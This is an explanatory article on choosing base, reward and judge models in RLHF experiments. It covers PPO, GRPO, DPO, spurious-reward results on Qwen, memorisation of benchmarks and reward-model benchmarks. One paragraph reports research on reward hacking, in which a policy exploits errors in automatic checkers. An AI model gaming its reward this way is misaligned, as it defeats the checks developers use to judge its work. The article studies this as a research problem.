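# How RLHF experiments choose their base, reward and judge models

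## The models in an RLHF experiment and what each one does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and produces text by drawing one token after another. Pretraining on a large body of text makes a model fluent but does not reliably make it do what a user asks. RLHF is meant to make it do so more reliably. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their comparisons, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The method became widely known with ChatGPT in late 2022.

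An RLHF experiment uses several language models, and the researcher has to choose each one. These choices affect one another. A reward model that works well for one trained model can work badly for another, and a grader that resembles the reward model may repeat its mistakes.

### One prompt through a training run

Many later experiments follow the pattern of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team started from the pretrained GPT-3 and trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One of their sample prompts, which asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, helps illustrate the steps.

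The run begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example responses. Contractors wrote answers to similar prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples. The resulting SFT model can already answer the career question passably. It is also the starting model for reinforcement learning, meaning the checkpoint (saved state) from which training continues. Papers often call the starting model the "base model", but elsewhere that term means a model that has only been pretrained.

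For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine responses, most of them from SFT models. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so about 33,000 prompts yielded several hundred thousand comparisons. The researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number.

Reinforcement learning then starts. The model being trained is now called the policy, a term for any rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, which here is a response. The policy generates a new answer to the career prompt, the reward model scores it without a human reading it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

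This stage also uses two other models. The reference model is a frozen copy of the SFT model and is used to compute how probable the answer was before reinforcement learning began. The value model predicts, at each token, what reward the unfinished answer will earn, and the algorithm compares this prediction with the actual score. Reinforcement learning updates only the policy and the value model, since the reward model has already been trained.

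An evaluator grades the trained model. InstructGPT's evaluators were people, who compared responses to prompts from customers who were not represented in the training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Since the same team of about 40 contractors had supplied the training rankings, the figure could have reflected only that team's taste. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a separate group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

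### From comparisons to a score

A contractor's ranking says which of two responses is better, whereas the training algorithm needs a number for each response. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

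Suppose the scores for two answers to the career prompt are 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a contractor prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the contractor's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. The correction to the score difference is also about 2.7 times as large if the contractor chose B. Comparisons that contradict the current scores therefore change the reward model most, whether they reflect real information or labelling mistakes.

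Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability as scores of 2 and 1. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. A reward of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and raw scores from two reward models aren't comparable. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

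The comparisons are noisy, too. Contractors on the InstructGPT project agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted choices with 72.4% accuracy for the people who had labelled their training data and 69.6% for other people.

### Reward minus a penalty for distance

During reinforcement learning the policy does not maximise the reward alone. The usual objective is the expected value of

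r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where x is the prompt, y a response that the policy has generated, π(y | x) the policy's probability for that response, and π₀(y | x) the frozen reference copy's probability for it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of its starting model. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

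Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. If an answer has a reward of 1.5 and the policy now gives it 22,000 times the probability that the reference copy does, the penalty is 0.02 times the natural logarithm of 22,000, which is about 10. The penalty is therefore about 0.2, which lowers the reward to about 1.3. For an answer of 100 tokens, a ratio of 22,000 means that the policy gives each token a probability about 10% higher, on average, than the reference copy does.

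The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves outside that range. It limits over-optimisation, the stage of training when the score still rises but true quality falls. The objective for the main InstructGPT models also included a term that rewarded assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF had lowered results on several public language benchmarks.

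### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N

The InstructGPT run used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each token, PPO estimates an advantage, which is roughly the reward obtained minus the value model's prediction. It raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Once the probability has moved in that direction by more than a set proportion of its old value (20% for InstructGPT), the token stops contributing to the update, so a single batch of responses cannot change the policy drastically.

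Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, does not use a value model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

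Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also removes the reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself, replacing each response's score with β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for that response and the reference copy's. In its standard form, DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs and generates no new responses during training.

Best-of-N doesn't train the policy. A model generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Trying out a reward model this way takes little compute. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 but ran PPO with only 17.

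| Method | Policy | Frozen reference copy | Reward model | Value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | trained | for the KL penalty | scores each response | trained |
| GRPO | trained | for the KL penalty | scores each response | none |
| DPO | trained | for the loss | none | none |
| Best-of-N | unchanged | none | picks the answer | none |

Researchers can remove the reference copy from PPO and GRPO by setting β to zero. According to Lambert, many do this when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers. A program that checks the answers can also replace the reward model in this kind of training.

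PPO uses more models than DPO, but that does not guarantee a better policy. Malik and colleagues started PPO from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and their best run reached 60.7. A DPO model trained on the same preference data scored 60.3. The PPO score is the best of many runs and checkpoints, so the 0.4-point difference is weak evidence about which method is better.

### Scores and verdicts

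Researchers make a reward model by replacing the layer of a language model that outputs token probabilities with a small one that outputs a single number. A judge model keeps the original layer and outputs text. It may need only a prompt, although some developers train models specially for judging.

Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The prompt contains a user's question and two assistants' answers. The judge must write a short comparison, then give its verdict (A, B or a tie) in a fixed format so that a program can find it. It must also ignore the order and length of the answers and the assistants' names, all of which can bias judges. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, as this prompt requires, is called a reasoning judge.

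A researcher can change a judge's criteria by rewriting a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons. But a judge takes more computation than a reward model, because it generates its verdict token by token, while a reward model reads the response once. Judges' ratings also tend to be coarse. When Malik and colleagues had judges rate responses from 1 to 10, several of the four candidates for a prompt often received the same rating. This would matter in GRPO, because if every response in a group gets the same rating, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

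Lambert writes that judges tend to be less accurate than reward models on tests designed for reward models. The gap looks small in the 2025 RewardBench 2 results. An 8-billion-parameter reward model led with 84.1, a 72-billion-parameter judge followed with 82.1, and judges took three of the top five places.

### What researchers use a judge for

A judge can label preference data in place of the contractors. Malik and colleagues trained many of their reward models on 270,000 pairs labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The feedback in such an experiment comes largely from a model, though the procedure is still called RLHF. Any systematic error in the labels passes into the reward model and from there into the policy. DPO has the same problem because it trains on the same kind of labels.

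The judge can also supply the reward during training, in place of a reward model. It rates the policy's response in writing, and a program converts the rating into a number for PPO or GRPO. The judge's errors have a more direct effect here, because training makes highly rated answers more likely even when the judge has overrated them.

Finally, a judge can grade the trained policy, usually by comparing its responses with those of a fixed baseline. The score is how often the judge picks the policy's response. AlpacaEval, a common test of instruction-following, works this way. Mistakes at this stage distort the reported results but don't change the policy.

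Using one judge for two of these jobs can hide its errors. If it overrates long answers when labelling, the policy learns to write them, and the judge overrates them again in the final grading. The policy then appears to have improved, and no other result in the experiment contradicts this. InstructGPT's second group of contractors was a safeguard against the same problem with human labellers. With judges, a researcher can use a grader that had no part in the training, or tests that need no judge. In the best-of-16 experiments of Malik and colleagues, six of the seven tests had answers or instructions that a program could check, and the seventh was AlpacaEval.

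### Family and lineage

Many models descend from the same few pretrained ones, so a grader with a different name may not be independent. A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name and with related pretraining, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers often include models that others have built from these. A model's lineage is the exact chain of checkpoints it came from.

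Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both began as Llama 3.1 8B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Meta trained it further and released the result as Instruct. The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned the same base model on different examples to produce Tulu 3 8B SFT, then trained that model further to produce Tulu 3 8B DPO. The two Tulu models therefore share all their training through the end of supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct shares only their pretraining.

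Papers use "lineage" loosely. Malik and colleagues place all three models in the "Llama 8B Base lineage" at one point, but elsewhere treat a reward model built from Instruct as mismatched with a Tulu policy. The narrower sense is more useful for describing an experiment because the mismatch is easy to miss. Instruct and Tulu have the same size and architecture and split text into the same tokens, so a reward model built from Instruct runs in a Tulu training loop without an error.

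## Choosing the model that will be trained

Researchers usually choose the policy's starting model first in an RLHF experiment, because it limits their other choices. It determines how much memory training needs and what kinds of response the reward model will have to score. Researchers look for a model that has published weights and a known training history, is small enough to train with the compute they have, and already shows some of the behaviour they want to study, though few models meet all of these criteria.

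### Weights, size and training data

PPO, GRPO and DPO change a model's weights, so researchers need access to them. Companies that sell access to a model usually provide only its responses. Most academic experiments therefore start from models with published weights, such as Llama, Qwen, Pythia or OLMo.

Available memory then limits the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 6.9 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, and PPO uses up to four models at once. The two models being trained also need space for gradients and optimiser state, which take up several times as much memory as the parameters.

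*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduced a 2020 OpenAI experiment that used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Summaries are short, so training takes little compute, and errors in them are easier to spot than errors in general instruction-following. The team used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on machines with eight H100 GPUs. For the largest model, they had to move the frozen reference copy and the reward model from GPU memory to the machine's main memory.

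They repeated the training with four random seeds at each size and used one learning rate throughout. GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. At 1 billion parameters, two runs earned high rewards but won less than 20% of comparisons, and their summaries ran words together without spaces. A single run at that size could have misrepresented the method. These failures can't be attributed to policy size alone, because the reward model was equally small. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger reward models.

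Pythia suits comparisons of this kind because the non-profit lab EleutherAI built it for research. The suite, released in 2023, has eight model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the same public text in the same order, so a difference between two sizes doesn't come from different pretraining data. It also published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI likewise released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models.

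Pythia's pretraining data and intermediate checkpoints are public, so a researcher can search the data for a test problem or compare a model with its own earlier checkpoints. Researchers can't do the same search for Llama or Qwen, because their developers haven't published the full pretraining data. But Pythia is weak by current standards, and a finding from it may not hold for the stronger models that people use.

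### The training stage and the behaviour's starting rate

Developers often release a model at several stages of training, and the right stage to start from depends on the question. *Tulu 3* (2024) aimed to produce a good final model, so it used preference fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. A researcher who wants to know what reinforcement learning can do by itself might start from a pretrained model instead. But some of the improvement may then come from learning the expected answer format, which supervised fine-tuning could have taught.

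The starting model must also produce the behaviour under study often enough for training to reinforce it. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of responses and GRPO generates 16 responses to each prompt. The chance that at least one of them shows the behaviour is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If the rate is 0.01%, the chance falls to about 0.16%. Nearly every group of 16 then lacks the behaviour, so rewarding it gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. If the behaviour already appears in almost every response, training can barely increase its rate.

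*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) examines four habits that a model may have before reinforcement learning: checking its work, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and reasoning backwards from the goal. Models that already showed these habits improved more readily during training. When a small amount of fine-tuning introduced the habits into models that lacked them, those models also improved substantially during reinforcement learning. This intervention is better evidence that the habits contribute to improvement than a comparison between model families, which differ in many other ways.

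The choice of model also matters in research on reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, notes that a policy can't exploit an error if it is too weak to produce the response that is wrongly rewarded. In one experiment it covers, Llama 3.1 8B resisted hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not, so a test on Llama alone could have made the reward look safe.

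### Selecting the SFT checkpoint

A researcher who fine-tunes the starting model also has to decide which checkpoint to keep. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may not be the best one. Validation loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to example responses that it hasn't trained on. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs (passes through the data). The models overfitted on validation loss after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

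The team therefore selected its final SFT models by their reward-model scores on validation prompts because, according to the appendix, these scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. This is probably because the loss depends on one contractor's exact wording. A model can become overconfident about its own phrasing, which raises the loss, and still write better answers.

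The models selected by reward score were the SFT baselines in the human evaluations, but PPO started from a separate set of models, described in the appendix. Ouyang and colleagues trained these for only two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in, because they had found that this helped PPO. They chose the learning rate that gave low loss on both the demonstrations and the pretraining text.

Using the reward model to choose PPO's starting checkpoint might have favored one whose responses the reward model already overrates, and training would then have reinforced that error. Huang and colleagues trained each SFT model for one epoch at a fixed learning rate, so they didn't need to select a checkpoint. This is easier to reproduce, although a search might have found better checkpoints.

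### Random rewards that raised Qwen's scores

In early 2025, several groups reported that language models could improve at mathematics with very little supervision, sometimes from a single example. Much of this work used Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how poor the reward could be before the improvement disappeared. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

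| Reward | What earned it | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | matching the known solution | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | matching the model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | matching a wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | chance alone | +21.4 |
| Format | putting the answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Shao and colleagues tested all five rewards on other model families as well as Qwen2.5-Math. The spurious rewards that helped Qwen often produced no gain for Llama 3 or OLMo 2, and in some cases accuracy fell. If the researchers had tested only Qwen2.5-Math, all five rewards would have appeared to work. *Checking the Checkers* reports that even for Qwen, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen2.5 models came out.

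Random rewards contain no information about the response, so their average effect on the policy should be zero. Shao and colleagues traced the improvement to clipping, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. If a token has a probability of 0.5 and the limit is 20%, clipping blocks further increases once the probability rises above 0.6, but still allows decreases. It does the opposite once the probability falls below 0.4, and the two effects roughly cancel.

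For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is impossible to reach, while the lower limit is 0.68, which the policy can reach. Clipping can therefore block decreases in this token's probability but never increases, so the probability tends to rise over many random updates. In this way, behavior that the model is already confident in becomes more common regardless of the reward.

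One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math is what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. The model writes a solution as a Python program and works out the program's output without running it. Under spurious rewards, the share of responses with code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%, and Qwen2.5-Math tends to be more accurate when it reasons this way. *Spurious Rewards* also reports runs without clipping, in which results varied more and accuracy improved little or not at all on average. This supports the clipping explanation, at least in that training setup.

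### Reasoning habits or memorised answers

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) proposed that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked to continue, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

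One truncated problem ended at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems in a version of the LiveMathBench test from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release. Wu and colleagues reported similar signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3 models.

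They then built a test that no model could have memorised. A program generated arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, and the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems. The answers had many decimal places, so the model would almost never have matched one exactly. The team therefore rewarded close answers, subtracting half the absolute error and half the relative error from 1, with each error capped at 1. An answer of 100.2 to a problem whose solution is 100 would earn about 0.9.

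Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly destroyed the model's ability. Wu and colleagues concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from memorised answers rather than mathematical skill.

The first test is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. The second is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being unseen. They involve long decimal arithmetic, and Wu and colleagues report that Qwen's token probabilities on ten-step problems were typically around 0.5. At that level, clipping would have little average effect under Shao and colleagues' explanation too. The two teams agree that clipping strengthens what the model already does confidently, but disagree about whether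 this is mainly code reasoning or the recall of stored answers.

Some of the apparent gain may also come from poor measurement of the starting model. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard formatting for a conversation, sharply lowered the pretrained models' scores. Training taught the model to handle the template, and much of its improvement only restored the score it could already reach without one. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore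 the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen's internal layers and supports the memorisation account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasises the model's strength. It argues that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident, so training does it less damage. The paper also reports that clipping makes the policy's responses more predictable, but that this alone is not enough to improve accuracy. Its theory allows for gains on tests that the model hasn't memorised.

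An experiment with two OLMo 2 checkpoints challenges part of that explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) trained both checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 matched pairs of 500 updates each, and the two still ended up with different results. Accidental rewards for wrong answers can't explain the difference because both checkpoints received identical ones, so something in the checkpoints themselves must have affected what they learned. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) treats the overall question as open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

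### How far this carries over to human preferences

The reward in these experiments came from checking answers to mathematics problems, not from a reward model trained on people's comparisons. The clipping argument should carry over, because PPO clips updates in much the same way and the argument doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. Memorisation matters less directly, since a request for career advice has no single answer for the model to recall.

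The effect may also be smaller in a typical RLHF run, which starts from a fine-tuned model. When Wu and colleagues applied the same training to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, its gains were marginal compared with those of the pretrained version.

A similar danger in RLHF is that training strengthens a habit the final judge happens to favour. Suppose the starting model tends to write long answers with many headings, and the judge favours them. The win rate could then rise even if the reward model had learned nothing useful about quality. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as a control. An RLHF researcher could do this by shuffling the reward model's scores among the responses to each prompt and training a second policy on the shuffled scores. Any improvement in the second policy can't come from the reward model's ability to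 tell those responses apart.

Huang and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence that the starting model matters when the preferences come from humans. They used the same data, code and learning rate for all three Pythia sizes, yet some 1-billion-parameter runs collapsed while the larger models worked well. The choice of starting model affected both the policy and the reward model in this experiment.

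### What testing several families can rule out

Testing a method on a second model family can show that a result doesn't depend on something unique to the first. Shao and colleagues' result with random rewards on Qwen did not hold on Llama and OLMo. The comparison is most useful when the families differ in the suspected cause of the result. Llama 3.1 8B is a good check on memorisation of MATH-500 because it could complete few of the problems.

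Even when a training method succeeds in several model families, the result may have other explanations. Developers draw on much of the same web text, so a test that leaked into one model's pretraining data may have leaked into another's. A badly chosen prompt can lower every model's starting score and make training look effective in all of them. If all the runs use the same judge, its biases can affect every comparison. Wu and colleagues recommend uncontaminated tests as well as several model families. Researchers also need fair baselines and a different judge to address the other two problems.

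A method that fails on a second model family isn't necessarily useless. The second model may rarely produce the behaviour that the method reinforces, or it may need a different learning rate. Researchers can test the first possibility as in Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiment, by introducing the behaviour through a little fine-tuning and then repeating the training. If the method then works, it needs a model that already produces the behaviour, which the original experiment didn't reveal.

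Results from one model don't necessarily hold for the rest of its family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its Instruct version responded differently to spurious rewards, as did the two OLMo 2 checkpoints. Researchers replicating an experiment therefore need to name the exact checkpoint they used, including its size and training stage.

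## Choosing the model from which the reward model is built

Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model on preference pairs. In December 2024, about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, then the most popular test of reward models, were built from Meta's Llama 3 models. Llama is a reasonable choice, but few developers had compared it with alternatives. The starting model affects how accurate the reward model is, and also which answers it scores highest when the preference pairs give little guidance.

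### What preference training changes

A language model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which carries information about the text so far. A reward model's new output layer multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. The hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so the new layer has only about 4,096 weights, and the billions of other parameters come from the starting model.

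Preference training can adjust those parameters too, but it uses far less text than pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on about 77,000 pairs of responses, cutting off each response and its prompt at a combined 1,024 tokens. One pass through this data is at most 158 million tokens. They started from a Llama model that Meta had pretrained on about 9 trillion tokens, more than 50,000 times as many.

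The preference pairs also don't cover many comparisons. A contractor's preference for a clear summary over a muddled one doesn't show whether "freedom" should score higher than "love". The reward model will still score the two words differently, and the difference probably depends largely on what the starting model had already learned.

### Forty starting models and one set of responses

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) reports the broadest comparison. It covers reward models built from 40 chat models by about ten developers, including Meta, Google, Alibaba, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The chat models range from 494 million to 10.3 billion parameters, the largest size the researchers' hardware could train.

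They trained each model in two ways. One was the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of responses. The other was regression, for which people had rated each response on several attributes, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. If h is the last hidden state, y the list of human ratings and W the new layer's weights, then

loss = mean squared error between Wh and y.

This gives several predicted ratings per response, but a reward model must output a single score. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore searched for the weighted sum of the ratings that best predicted people's choices on a separate set of response pairs. For example, if the weights are 0.8 for correctness, 0.4 for coherence and −0.3 for verbosity, a response with predicted ratings of 3.5, 4 and 2 scores 2.8 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 3.8.

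The two training sets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference, contain the same responses with different kinds of label. The team tried ten learning rates for each model under each objective, so a model is less likely to score poorly just because the learning rate suited other models better. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of responses in four categories (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning).

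To keep the comparison fair, one study divided the models into three size groups and compared each model with the Llama 3.1 or 3.2 model in its group.

| Size of starting model | Bradley–Terry: Llama | Bradley–Terry: best | Regression: Llama | Regression: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 55.6 | 69.9 (Gemma 2 2B) | 67.8 | 78.6 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) |
| 3 to 6 billion | 56.9 | 70.5 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 77.7 | 80.8 (Qwen2.5 3B) |
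| 6 billion or more | 68.7 | 76.1 (Qwen2.5 7B) | 83.2 | 88.1 (Gemma 2 9B) |

The gains over Llama range from 3 to 14 percentage points, and the best model in every group is a Qwen2.5 or a Gemma 2. Size explains part of the largest gain, since Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters and the Llama model in its group has 1.2 billion. Most of the advantage remains when the sizes are closer, as Qwen2.5 1.5B beats the same Llama model by 11 points under the same objective.

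The ranking also depends on the training objective. Falcon3 10B, from the Technology Innovation Institute, came third of the 40 models under regression with 85.9, but its Bradley–Terry score of 57.7 was among the ten lowest. Regression gave the higher score for 37 of the 40. Ahrabian and colleagues also report more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss, so a low score under that loss may reflect poor training rather than an unsuitable starting model.

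The small training set is another reason for caution. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 68.7 with the Bradley–Terry loss in this study, but it scored 89.3 on the same benchmark when Malik and colleagues trained it with the same kind of loss on the 270,000 Tulu pairs. The starting model may matter most when preference data are scarce. If so, a developer with a large dataset should expect smaller gaps than those in the table.

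### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the best candidates

The 40-model comparison took about 4,500 GPU-hours. Using published benchmark results would take much less compute, so Ahrabian and colleagues tested whether those results could predict which models would make good reward models. Several of the roughly 30 benchmarks they examined had correlations of 0.8 or more with RewardBench accuracy. ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, was the best predictor overall.

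A developer choosing a model cares mainly about the top of the list, though. The team measured this as coverage:

coverage at k = (number of models in both top-k lists) / k.

If two of the five best models on a benchmark are also among the five best reward models, coverage at 5 is 0.4. Even the benchmarks with high correlations had low coverage near the top, so each was a poor guide by itself.

The wide range of models probably explains how both results can be true. Under regression, scores ran from 53.9 to 88.1, and almost any benchmark can separate a model with 0.5 billion parameters from one with 9 billion. The ten best reward models were only about seven points apart, so small differences decide their order.

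The team got better results with a formula that combined two coding tests, a test of recognising toxic text, a test of following instructions and the number of parameters. For lists of five to ten models, its coverage was on average 18% higher than that of the single benchmark with the highest correlation. However, they fitted the final formula to all 40 models and then used it to rank those same models, so it would probably do less well on models released later. A developer could use it to draw up a shortlist, but would still need to train reward models from the candidates.

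### The training runs in RewardBench 2

Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts came from real conversations and had not appeared in earlier tests, which reduces the risk that a starting model had already seen them.

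The benchmark has six parts: factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. Factuality tests whether a reward model detects false statements. Precise instruction-following uses constraints such as avoiding the letter "u", and focus contains responses that drift from the question. The ties part has prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones.

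Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, varying the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They trained each model on the 270,000 Tulu pairs, on 80,000 pairs that the AI company Skywork had collected from existing datasets, or on both. The scores below come from each starting model's best run with both datasets.

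| Part of the benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu 3 70B SFT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 61.7 | 67.8 | 69.9 |
| Factuality | 74.7 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| Instructions | 44.4 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 41.9 |
| Safety | 79.8 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| Focus | 81.4 | 90.7 | 77.8 | 86.5 |
| Ties | 87.6 | 76.4 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| Average | 73.3 | 72.8 | 72.2 | 76.1 |

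In mathematics, the reward model built from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than both of those built from 70-billion-parameter Llama models. It beat the one built from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct by 1.7 points, or about three of the 183 questions, which is too few to show that it is better. Still, it matched a model ten times its size, and its lead of about ten points over the one built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama is harder to attribute to chance. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and Malik and colleagues conclude that such skills carry over into the reward model.

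The preference data affected Qwen's advantage in mathematics. With the Tulu pairs alone, its lead over the 8-billion-parameter Llama was only 0.6 points. Skywork's own releases also show no consistent advantage for Qwen. In the 2025 results for its second series of reward models, the one built from Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than the one built from Qwen3 8B, both in mathematics (77.6 to 77.0) and on the overall average (84.1 to 78.4). Among the smaller models in the series, however, the one built from Qwen3 4B finished slightly ahead of the one built from Llama 3.2 3B.

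The choice of data could matter more than the choice of starting model. For Tulu 3 8B SFT, switching from the Tulu pairs to the Skywork pairs raised the focus score from 71.3 to 93.7 and lowered factuality from 74.3 to 62.9. Training settings also had large effects, with the average ranging from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and number of passes, even with the Tulu pairs and the same starting model. A developer who tunes these settings for one starting model and reuses them for another could easily blame the second model for poor results that the settings caused.

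The ranking of the Qwen and Llama models at the 7-to-8-billion-parameter size also depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. RewardBench 2 gives its six parts equal weight, so the 102 prompts in ties count as much as the 495 in focus, and Qwen leads by half a point. If every prompt counted equally, Llama would lead by about 79 to 76, because it does better on the two large parts, safety and focus. A developer who wants a reward model for a particular use would learn more from the scores on the relevant parts than from the average.

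A high benchmark score is also not enough to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning. In the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, reward models that scored well on the benchmark still produced weaker policies when they came from a different lineage than the policy.

### Pretrained, fine-tuned or fully post-trained

Developers have traditionally built reward models from SFT models. Many released models now go through further stages, such as DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so developers have more checkpoints to choose from. Both research teams compared checkpoints from different training stages of Tulu 3 8B, all trained from the same pretrained Llama model.

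| Starting model | Ahrabian and colleagues, RewardBench (regression) | Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 (Bradley–Terry) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base (pretrained only) | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final model | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The two columns use different tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. In both, the pretrained model gave the worst result. Supervised fine-tuning added 11.3 points in the first study and 3.3 in the second. In the first study, harder chat and safety improved most, by 17 and 20 points. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had given the model many examples of difficult conversations and unsafe requests.

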